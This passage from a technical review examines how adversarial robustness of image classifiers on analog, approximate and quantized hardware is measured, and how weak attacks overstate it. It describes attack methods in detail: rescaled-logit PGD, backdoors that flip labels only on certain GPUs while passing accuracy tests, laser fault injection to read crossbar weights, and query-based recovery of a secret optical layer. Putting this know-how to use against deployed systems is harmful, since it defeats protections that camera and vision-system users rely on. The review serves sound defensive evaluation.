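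Their repaired loss is the difference between the two logits. It simplifies the "difference of logits ratio", which divides this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. A ballot reader has only two classes, so it has no third logit. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD. "Mixed" training included artificial marks that were hard to classify.

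| Classifier and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, mixed | Logit difference | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
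| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Linear, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Linear, clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 13.8 | 0 |

Two of the warning signs described earlier appear when the attack uses cross-entropy. Three of the networks keep some accuracy at 255/255, which places no limit on the perturbation, and in the first row accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows. Both signs disappear when the attack uses the logit difference.

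At 4/255, the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles keeps 100% accuracy under attacks with either loss. The cross-entropy result is uninformative because the attack had no gradient to follow. The attack using the logit difference had a gradient and still failed to cause any errors, which is much better evidence that the network resists changes of that size.

Mahmood and colleagues also printed and scanned the altered bubbles. This attack was non-adaptive in a different way, because they computed the images using only the classifier and left out the printer, the scanner and the network that cleaned up the scans. At 16/255, the digital images fooled a small convolutional network every time, but the printed ones never did. An attacker who included the cleaning network and a model of the printer might do better.

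### Binarized networks

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to see zero gradients in undefended classifiers, but similar failures had already turned up in networks quantized for efficiency, which store their numbers with few bits. In the extreme case, a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggested that these networks mask gradients through large logits and through the jumps in a function built from binary steps. The logits were about four times larger in a binarized network than in its full-precision counterpart, but the jumps are harder to overcome.

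*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) showed how much of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks, then repeated the attack with rescaled logits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
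| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

The last network looked highly robust even after 20 restarts, yet the rescaled attack fooled it on almost every image. The binarized ResNet-18 had also shown two of the warning signs. Extra steps did not strengthen PGD, and images transferred from a full-precision network worked better than the white-box attack. A larger budget did make PGD more effective, so an evaluator who checked only the effect of the budget would have missed the problem.

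The rescaled attack multiplies every logit by the same positive number β before computing the loss, which leaves every classification unchanged. If β is too large, the probabilities reach 0 and 1 and the gradient vanishes. If β is too small, the probabilities are nearly equal and the gradient shrinks in proportion to β.

Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose β. The first sets β from the average sensitivity of the logits to the input, then lowers it if necessary to keep the correct class's probability below 99%. In the two-class example with a gap of 110, β must be below ln(99)/110, or about 0.042. At that limit, the scaled gap is about 4.6, the wrong class's probability is 1%, and PGD has a gradient with the right signs. The second tries many values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the input.

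Using a fixed β can weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained full-precision network, accuracy was 48.73% under ordinary PGD but 61.27% under PGD with β set to 0.1. This may be because, with many classes and nearly equal probabilities, the gradient points toward raising all the wrong logits at once instead of mainly the largest one.

Using the logits directly isn't always the best remedy either. PGD with the difference-of-logits loss reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights to 0%. When the activations were binary too, it reduced accuracy only to 4.57%, while rescaled cross-entropy reduced it to 0.03%.

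Binary weights don't always mask the gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in ImageNet networks that kept their first and last layers in full precision and scaled each layer's output, and ordinary PGD defeated these networks completely. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with binary weights, rescaling the attack lowered accuracy only from 41.34% to 40.76%. The robustness from adversarial training therefore mostly survived the better attack, unlike the apparent robustness from binarization, which disappeared.

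The belief that low precision protects networks persisted after these results. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2022), a survey, reports that low-precision models generally keep more accuracy under attack than full-precision models with the same structure. This may accurately summarize the published measurements, but many of them could come from the same weak attacks.

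### Multipliers that are wrong on purpose

Approximate computing saves energy by using simpler circuits that sometimes give wrong answers. Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a defence in *Defensive Approximation*. They simulated a multiplier whose adding circuits should each add three bits, A, B and the carry from the previous column. Instead, each circuit ignores the incoming carry and outputs B as the sum and A as the outgoing carry. This is correct for four of the eight possible inputs. If A is 1 and the other two bits are 0, for example, the result is 2 instead of 1.

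The errors are large but deterministic, so multiplying the same two numbers always gives the same wrong product. In 96% of the group's random tests, the product was too large in magnitude. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, falling from 97.93% to 97.67% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10.

Most of the reported robustness is against attacks that did not run through the faulty multiplier. The table gives each attack's success rate against the approximate network. Every attack succeeded 100% of the time against the exact network.

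| Attack | MNIST, computed on exact copy | CIFAR-10, computed on exact copy | MNIST, computed on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12 | 38 | 22 |
| PGD | 28 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 17 | 35 | 25 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 17 | 0 |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change to an input that fools the network they run on, and such attacks transfer poorly to other networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack's 1% success rate on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for the abstract's claim of up to 99% more robustness.

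For the last column, the attacker queried the approximate network, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute. PGD images computed on the substitute never succeeded against the approximate network, while those computed on the exact copy, without any knowledge of the multiplier, succeeded 28% of the time. The substitute was evidently a poorer model of the approximate network than the exact copy was. Attacks using Roy and colleagues' substitutes worked far better against crossbars, but those substitutes were trained on full class scores, which carry more information than labels.

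Guesmi and colleagues also ran a real adaptive test. The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks went through an emulation of the multiplier, which was so slow that each adversarial image took five to six days. The group therefore attacked only a small number of images. Both attacks could still fool the network, but the changes had to be larger. Image quality dropped by a further 4 decibels for Carlini-Wagner and 7.8 for DeepFool, compared with attacks on the exact network. These figures correspond to about 2.5 and 6 times the mean squared error, so the changes were roughly 1.6 and 2.5 times as large. (The paper's text gives similar error ratios but assigns them to the wrong attacks.)

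These figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, because a better search could find a smaller one. The approximate multiplier makes the network's function jump, which can mislead both attacks because they rely on gradients. The penalty was much larger for DeepFool than for Carlini-Wagner, whereas a network that was harder to fool would more likely have hindered both about equally, so some of the extra perturbation is probably due to poor searching. An additional check could have started from images that fool the exact network and shrunk the change as far as possible while still fooling the network with the emulated multiplier. This would have taken little extra work.

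Guesmi and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to higher confidence. The approximate network's top class led the next by more than 0.8 in probability on 74.5% of images, compared with less than 20% for the exact network. But doubling all the logits also raises confidence, and it doesn't protect any image. A multiplier that makes most products too large could have a similar effect, and larger logits also bring the gradient closer to vanishing.

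They found no gain in robustness from Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with fewer digits than 32-bit numbers but the same range. Its errors are orders of magnitude smaller than the multiplier's, so adversarial images computed in 32-bit arithmetic should still work against a network that runs in Bfloat16.

*Defending with Errors* (2022) again presents approximate computing as a defence. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) tests newer multipliers on networks as large as ResNet-50, in a time it describes as feasible. If emulation is now that fast, the five days needed for the earlier attack are no longer a reason to rely on transferred images.

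### Training on an undervolted GPU

A processor also makes errors when its supply voltage is too low, because its circuits switch too slowly to finish within a clock cycle. Earlier defences used these errors while the network was classifying images, typically by simulating them in software. An attack on such a defence has to include these errors in its computations and average over them.

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, instead lowered the voltage only during training. They ran a real Nvidia RTX 3090 at the lowest voltage at which training finished reliably. For two of their three networks, this was 0.806 volts instead of 1.031. The trained networks and the 100-step PGD attack used to test them both ran at normal voltage, so the deployed networks had no faults that the attack could have missed.

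This design avoids the mismatch that weakens the other results, so any gain must come from the weights that training produced. Omidi and colleagues report that undervolted training gave higher accuracy under attack for every network and data set, with or without adversarial training. The gain was smallest for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks.

The cause is less certain. When the group multiplied the same numbers a billion times to make the faults visible, nearly all the errors were in the less significant digits. Lowering the voltage during classification hardly changed a trained network's accuracy. Such faults resemble a change in rounding, which alone can make training produce a different network. The group used matching random seeds for each pair of networks, but that doesn't stop two runs from diverging once their arithmetic differs.

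A better control would be several networks trained at normal voltage with different seeds, which would show how much robustness varies without any faults. The gain appeared in every comparison, so chance is a less likely explanation, but gradient masking is still possible. If undervolted training produced larger logits, PGD with cross-entropy could be weaker against those networks. Repeating the attack with a loss based on the logits would test this.

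### When two processors disagree

Even two processors that work perfectly can give different results, because rounding makes addition depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A network's layers add up thousands of products, and how these are grouped depends on the processor's design.

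*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum that should equal 1, for which an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. If two processors' logits differ by about a millionth, the processors can label an image differently only when its top two logits are about that close. If the gap between the top two logits is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across images, roughly one image in ten million has a gap that small.

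Adversarial images are a special case because many attacks are designed to move towards the decision boundary. An attack that starts with a gap of 1 and halves it 20 times ends with a gap of about a millionth. The resulting image may work on the processor that computed it but fail on another. An attack that continues past the boundary avoids this problem, as it does on analog hardware.

Möller and colleagues showed that someone who controls the network can cause such disagreements deliberately. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen image received one label on one GPU and a different label on another. Across five GPU configurations and three kinds of network, this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of configurations that didn't compute identical results. The altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would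 be unlikely to reveal the change.

The attacker here changes the network rather than the image. Möller and colleagues say that natural differences between GPUs rarely change a label. So if the network comes from a trusted source, their result is no reason to distrust robust accuracy measured on a different GPU from the one in use. If the network is untrusted, a test on one machine can miss an error that appears only on another.

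Other settings can also change the result. Classifying several copies of the image together removed the disagreement on some combinations of network and GPU but barely reduced it on others. Switching a 32-bit network to mixed precision left 10% to 25% of the disagreements. Further training removed disagreements most reliably. After a single step on clean data, about 6% remained for one kind of network and less than 1% for the other two.

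### Proofs about a network that no machine runs

A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, but it applies only to the function it describes. Most verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while the real network rounds its results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial images that a verifier had ruled out. The verifier, MIPVerify, either proves that an image has no adversarial example within the budget or produces one. Like the network, it computes with rounded numbers, so its "proof" can be wrong even for the network in exact arithmetic.

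They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust. They then computed the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and nudged the changed image at random by less than a millionth. The permitted change was at most 0.1 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. In 18 cases, the network misclassified the changed image before any nudging. The table gives the number of successes out of 32 images for five ways of computing the same convolutions.

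| Processor and method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, the search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. These results show that a proof can fail on any of the five implementations, and that it can fail on one and hold on another. The success rate of about a quarter doesn't apply to verified images in general, because Jia and Rinard chose each image's brightness to put it at the very edge of what the verifier would accept.

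Some verifiers use looser bounds, which gives them a margin. One of these, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN accept a false claim when they designed the network themselves.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, for example 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, is not a reliable fix, because nothing guarantees that the margin covers the rounding error. A sound verifier has to track upper and lower limits on the rounding error through every calculation, including its own. Those limits depend on how the deployed network does its arithmetic, so switching to the Winograd method or to Bfloat16 can invalidate the proof.

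The same objection is much stronger for analog chips. A proof about the digital copy would have to allow for errors thousands of times larger than a GPU's, and read noise would also make the output random. For digital hardware, Jia and Rinard suggest quantizing the network so that the verifier and the processor can compute exactly the same values. Binarized networks, on which ordinary PGD gave such misleading results, already allow this and so can also make an exact proof possible.

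## Which attacker should an evaluation assume, and what should it report?

Without a proof of robustness, an evaluator can measure a network's robustness only by attacking it, and the result depends on how much the attacker knows about the chip. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an attacker who knows the whole system. Some hardware researchers doubt that such an attacker is realistic, because a chip's errors are hard to measure.

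### What may a chip's owner keep secret?

Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if its owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

Read noise passes both tests, as described earlier. Wire resistance fails the replacement test, since the owner would need a different chip to change it. Programming noise is borderline because, although rewriting the weights produces new errors, these stay the same long enough for an attacker to measure them.

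Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Besides guarding against criminals, they want to find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a deliberate search might find one quickly. An evaluator of a self-driving car's vision system should therefore use everything known about the chip, even if no criminal could do the same. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers are all outsiders calls for a different evaluation.

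### The argument from difficulty

Roy and colleagues point out that crossbar errors arise deep inside the chip, where an attacker can hardly reach them, and that manufacturers may not disclose the technology. They expect differences between chips to hinder attacks further. Lammie and colleagues add that accurate models of hardware that behaves randomly are hard to build and in many cases not feasible.

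These arguments show that an attack is expensive, not that adversarial examples are missing. Expense can be a real protection, but an evaluator who relies on it should estimate the cost in hours, queries or equipment. Accuracy under a cheaper attack doesn't measure that cost. It also depends heavily on what the attacker can get hold of:

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can learn | Attack to test |
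|---|---|---|
| Published weights only | The digital copy | PGD on the digital copy |
| A chip of the same model | The design and its typical errors | PGD on an emulator, or on several chips |
| Queries to the deployed system | Its scores or labels | Substitute networks, random search |
| The deployed chip itself | Its actual conductances | Hardware-in-the-loop PGD with measured weights |

Keeping the design secret doesn't stop an attacker who can buy a chip, measure its typical errors and build an emulator. The purchased chip doesn't reveal the target chip's programming errors, but not knowing them may not matter much, since attacks computed on a general model of IBM's chip worked about as well on the real one.

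An attacker who knows nothing about the circuits can still succeed by querying the network, as Roy and colleagues showed with attacks that used substitute networks. The owner can make this harder by limiting queries or returning only labels.

An attacker who holds the deployed chip can also measure it physically. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, simulated an attacker who shines a laser on a crossbar and watches the column currents, without controlling the inputs. The laser adds a small current at a memory device, and the resulting change in the column's output depends on the device's resistance. For a device of 10 kilohms, raising the added current from 10 to 40 microamperes increased the output change from 1.28 to 5.21 microamperes. Dividing the 30 added microamperes by the 3.93 that reached the output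 gives 7.63, and their fitted formula turns this into a resistance:

R = 1.501 × 7.63 − 1.47 ≈ 10 kilohms

The estimate for a 17-kilohm device left out of the fit was 16.94 kilohms, an error of 0.35%. A weight is the difference between two conductances, so its relative error can be larger than theirs. If the conductances are 20 and 18 microsiemens, errors of 0.35% in each could change the weight by up to 6.7%, but would not reverse its sign.

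Real measurements would probably be less precise than the simulated ones. Rahman and Burleson added current to one device at a time, although they say a real laser beam would hit several neighbouring devices. They also treated the devices as plain resistors. The simulation shows that hiding the inputs doesn't protect the weights on its own, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the weights from a real chip this way.

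Work on other attacks also gives little reason to trust hardware secrecy. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) reconstructed typical inputs from simulated memristive networks. Their attack averages over the hardware's noise and uses surrogate gradients for the spikes. Noise in the weights made the reconstructions worse, but errors in the neurons' thresholds made them up to 51.8% more similar to the originals. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that hardware variability doesn't inherently protect privacy.

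In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) recovered information about a network's input images from the power use of a reconfigurable digital chip. Their countermeasure, which replaced pixel values by a fixed rule, reduced the network's accuracy more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on the altered images largely defeated it. The attack requires two customers to share a chip, which commercial cloud services don't yet allow.

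### The hardest case: an optical layer with unknown weights

A crossbar's published weights are at least a good first guess at the weights it really uses. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, removed even that starting point. They replaced one layer of an image classifier with an optical co-processor from the French company LightOn, which sends light through a scattering material. The device computes

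m = |Ux|²

Here x is a vector of zeros and ones, U is a fixed random matrix of complex numbers, and m is the brightness that a sensor records. The scattering material determines U, and even the chip's owner doesn't know its entries.

The group trained the layers before the device with a random projection of the output error in place of the true gradient. They then attacked the network with 50 steps of PGD, replacing the missing gradient with either the same random projection or BPDA. The BPDA attack used a smooth curve in place of the rounding to zeros and ones, and a different random matrix in place of U. Accuracy under attack was 20 to 40 points higher than for an ordinary network, and BPDA was no more effective than the random projection.

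A random matrix unrelated to U is a very poor substitute for it, so this result mainly shows that an attacker must learn something about U. Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone with direct access to the device can recover U. For 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach a relative error of 32% and 19 hours to reach 8%.

The network in the white-box tests was much smaller, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. The method's running time grows with MN log N, where N is the number of inputs and M the number of outputs. If that scaling holds at the smaller size, recovery would be about 360 times faster and reach 8% error in roughly three minutes.

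The secret passes the replacement test, because changing the wavelength of the light produces a new matrix and the owner then has to retrain only the classifier. This takes as little as ten minutes in the follow-up paper, *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021). An attacker with lasting access to the device could therefore recover each new matrix faster than the owner could adapt.

ROPUST adds the optical layer to networks that already have adversarial training. It improved robust accuracy for all nine networks tested, against attacks that again used a random matrix in place of U in the backward pass. The group also simulated attackers with partial knowledge of U by mixing the true matrix with a random one. Robustness fell sharply once the attacker's matrix was moderately accurate. They report that a real recovery algorithm does not reach that accuracy, because it finds a different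 matrix from U that reproduces the device's outputs.

That explanation is not fully convincing. An attacker needs the derivative of |Ux|², not U itself. Any matrix that reproduces the outputs for every input gives the right derivative if the attacker differentiates the whole recovered function. A matrix that only roughly reproduces the outputs may still give poor gradients, so the experiment provides some evidence about today's algorithms.

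An attacker might not need access to the device at all. In ROPUST, each class score is a weighted sum of the device's outputs, and each output is a squared sum over the binary inputs sⱼ. Multiplying out the squares gives

score = Σⱼ≤ₖ Aⱼₖ sⱼ sₖ

With 512 binary inputs, each class has 131,328 unknown coefficients Aⱼₖ, however many outputs the device has. An attacker who knows the earlier layers can compute the sⱼ for any image, read the class scores, and fit the coefficients by least squares. In principle, about 131,000 sufficiently varied queries would be enough for all classes. Cappelli and colleagues' black-box attacks used up to 15,000 queries on a single image, so they could use about as many queries on nine images. Rounding in the device and a lack of variety in the inputs would raise the number needed to fit the coefficients. Neither paper reports such an attack, so it is uncertain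 whether it would work, but it is the obvious one to try before concluding that the secret is safe.

Results from a related device suggest that this could work. *Physical unclonable functions* are objects whose random structure serves as a fingerprint, and some scatter light in the same way. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) describes an earlier attack that predicted the light patterns of one optical type with very high accuracy.

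The optical defence also resisted attacks that don't use gradients. The best of these succeeded on every image against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but on only 70% of images against the defended one. Keeping the weights secret cannot explain this, because these attacks don't need them. The group traced the resistance to the combination of rounding the inputs to zeros and ones and then applying the random matrix. In a separate test, rounding alone lowered the strongest attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points, the matrix alone had almost no effect, and the two together lowered it by about 40. An evaluator would still have to check whether this combination removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find.

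### When is a non-adaptive result useful?

Suppose a company downloads a public image classifier and runs it on analog chips in its cameras without saying which chips. An attacker who wants to fool as many users' copies of the classifier as possible, and prepares images on the digital version, has no reason to adapt them to these cameras. Accuracy under a non-adaptive attack then estimates how often the cameras would classify such images correctly.

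The estimate is valid only if the attacker cannot see the cameras' predictions and doesn't guess the hardware. The evaluator should run several non-adaptive attacks, including some that continue well past the decision boundary, because an attacker who knows only the weights can still choose the images that transfer best. Carlini and colleagues would reject even this use, but it seems reasonable if the report states the assumption next to the number, since the protection would end if a chip's design leaked.

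A non-adaptive result cannot show that the hardware makes a network robust. It also cannot show which of two chips is safer, since the more distorted chip may score higher only because the attack fits it less well. It is the wrong measure for a chip on public sale or a network behind a public service, because attackers can buy the chip or query the network.

### From checklists to standard attacks

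Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that well-known attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers had tuned those settings on earlier defences. They provide a checklist of common mistakes but ask readers not to follow it blindly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues went further in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), tailoring attacks to the peculiarities of each defence.

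Designing a tailored attack takes skill, and two evaluators may design different ones. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one is the Square Attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses AutoAttack.

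Using several kinds of attack can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a defence that had kept 32.32% accuracy when its inventors attacked it with PGD. APGD reduced this to 8.16%, and an attack that looks for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification reduced it to 0.71%.

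AutoAttack doesn't adapt itself to a chip, however. If an evaluator runs it on the digital copy and tests the resulting images on the chip, the attack is strong but still non-adaptive. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need a gradient, so if the evaluator runs it on the chip, a poor approximation of the chip's derivative weakens all three. This may have happened with ROPUST, whose AutoAttack results relied on the random matrix. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image after the first success, which on a noisy chip may be a chance error.

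Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026 is uneven. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* combined AutoAttack with averaging in its evaluation, and Sorrentino et al. and Etim et al. each adapted their attacks to the system they tested. Among the hardware studies of adversarial examples, Lammie et al. ran attacks on the chip but did not describe averaging, and Kang and Baek left AutoAttack to future work.

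### Compute in three places, score on the chip

To apply this guidance to a network on an analog chip, the evaluator computes attacks on the digital copy, on an emulator and on the chip itself, then tests all the resulting images on the chip. An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

On a noisy chip, "fails" has to become a probability. Let p(x, a) be the share of passes on which the chip classifies image x correctly after attack a. For N test images, the robust accuracy is

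(1/N) Σₓ minₐ p(x, a)

The minimum applies to each image separately, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose the chip classifies one image correctly on 90% of passes after the digital attack and 20% after the chip attack. For a second image, the figures are 10% and 60%. The digital attack leaves an average accuracy of 50% and the chip attack leaves 40%, but an attacker who picks the stronger attack for each image leaves 15%. The options should also include the unchanged image, so that an attack that corrects an error doesn't raise the reported accuracy.

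Picking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes the chip look worse than it is. If the chip classifies an image correctly on 90% of passes under every attack, and the evaluator runs five attacks for ten passes each, the lowest of the five scores will average about 78%. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of passes to choose the attack and a fresh set to score it.

This rule prevents a bad emulator from inflating the reported accuracy. In Roy and colleagues' mismatched test, described earlier, the crossbar's accuracy was 43.45% on adversarial images made with the wrong emulator and 17.56% on those made with the digital copy. Under the rule, the reported accuracy would be at most 17.56%, and lower if the emulator attack succeeded on any image where the other attack failed.

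An evaluator can save a lot of time on the chip by starting with attacks on the digital copy and the emulator, setting aside images that already fail on nearly every pass, and running the slow hardware-in-the-loop attack only on the rest. Starting that attack from the best image found so far saves more time.

### Checks on the attacks

The procedure only works if at least one of the attacks is good. Several checks can reveal a poor one:

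- **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** If accuracy levels off above zero, the search has stalled. Reaching zero is weaker evidence, because a non-adaptive attack can also get there with a large enough budget.
- **Double the number of steps, then the number of passes per gradient.** The evaluator should continue until neither lowers accuracy further, and test different step sizes along the way. Steps and passes can partly replace each other, so changing only one may hide a problem.
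- **Run gradient-free attacks with enough queries.** Cappelli and colleagues chose 15,000 queries because that let their strongest attack fool the ordinary network on every image. Roy and colleagues' 30 queries were too few even on the digital copy. A noisy chip needs more, because the attacker has to repeat queries.
- **Compare attacks image by image.** Carlini and colleagues expect very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails. Many such images suggest a masked gradient, one of the warning signs described earlier.
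- **Include an attack that uses only labels.** Such attacks need many more queries, but distorted or hidden scores cannot mislead them.
- **Fix the noise in the emulator.** An attack that fails even against one fixed noise pattern has a problem that averaging won't solve.

### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for signs of failure in an attack whose correct result nobody knows. Carlini and colleagues suggested also trying new attacks on deliberately broken networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues turned this into a standard test. For each test image, it works as follows:

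1. The evaluator draws random images well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. The network processes all of them up to its last layer, and the evaluator records the values that reach that layer.
3. A new last layer learns to give the original and inner images one label and the edge images another. The evaluator rescales its outputs to the range of the old layer, since very large or small scores can disable an attack.
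4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each edge image is a known adversarial example. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the modified network.

A good attack should succeed almost every time in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, who set the pass mark at a 95% success rate. They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed.

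In one case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images, although every image had one. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased the success rate to 100%. The corrected attack then reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The test is too easy if the new layer assigns the wrong label to a region so large that random guessing will find it. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search with about as many samples as the attack has queries. They start with the hardest version of the test and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search does nearly as well on that version, the attack's success is weak evidence that it is effective. One flawed evaluation passed because its test was so easy that random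 search succeeded on more than 75% of images.

Another passed because the attack itself worked, even though the researchers had used it wrongly. They pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which corrected some of the network's mistakes. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

On an analog chip, the crossbars can compute the values for the last layer while a processor applies the new layer in software, so the evaluator doesn't need to reprogram any devices. Because of read noise, the evaluator should first run repeated passes to confirm that the planted image nearly always gets the wrong label and the original nearly always gets the right one.

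An evaluator can use the same test to tell whether an attack failed because the search was weak or because the digital copy doesn't match the chip. The evaluator also attaches the new layer to the copy, checks that the planted example still works there, and computes the attack on the copy. If the resulting images fool the copy but not the chip, the search worked and the mismatch caused the failure. If they don't fool the copy either, the search is too weak.

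### What to disclose

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends specific claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. For a chip, "full white-box access" is still ambiguous, so a report should also state:

- what the attacker knows about the weights, the chip's design and the individual chip, and whether the attacker can query or measure it
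- where each attack was computed and scored, with clean accuracy on every platform
- the budget and pixel scale, the loss, the number and size of steps, restarts and queries, and the stand-in used for the chip's gradient
- the number of passes for each gradient and each score, and which noise changed between computing and scoring
- how closely the emulator matches the chip, and how the evaluator measured this
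- the number of chips and test images, the time since programming and the operating temperature
- accuracy under each attack separately, as well as the combined result, with its sampling error

A complete claim, with invented numbers, might read: "One hour after programming, one chip correctly classifies an average of 40% of 1,000 test images per pass, using the most effective of five attacks for each image and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacker has the weights and can run and measure this chip."

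Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and the trained network. When some of that group re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A chip cannot be downloaded, so hardware researchers would also need to release the emulator, the measured conductances, and the adversarial images with the chip's recorded outputs. Others could then use the emulator to look for better attacks and send the resulting images to the chip's owner to test on the chip.
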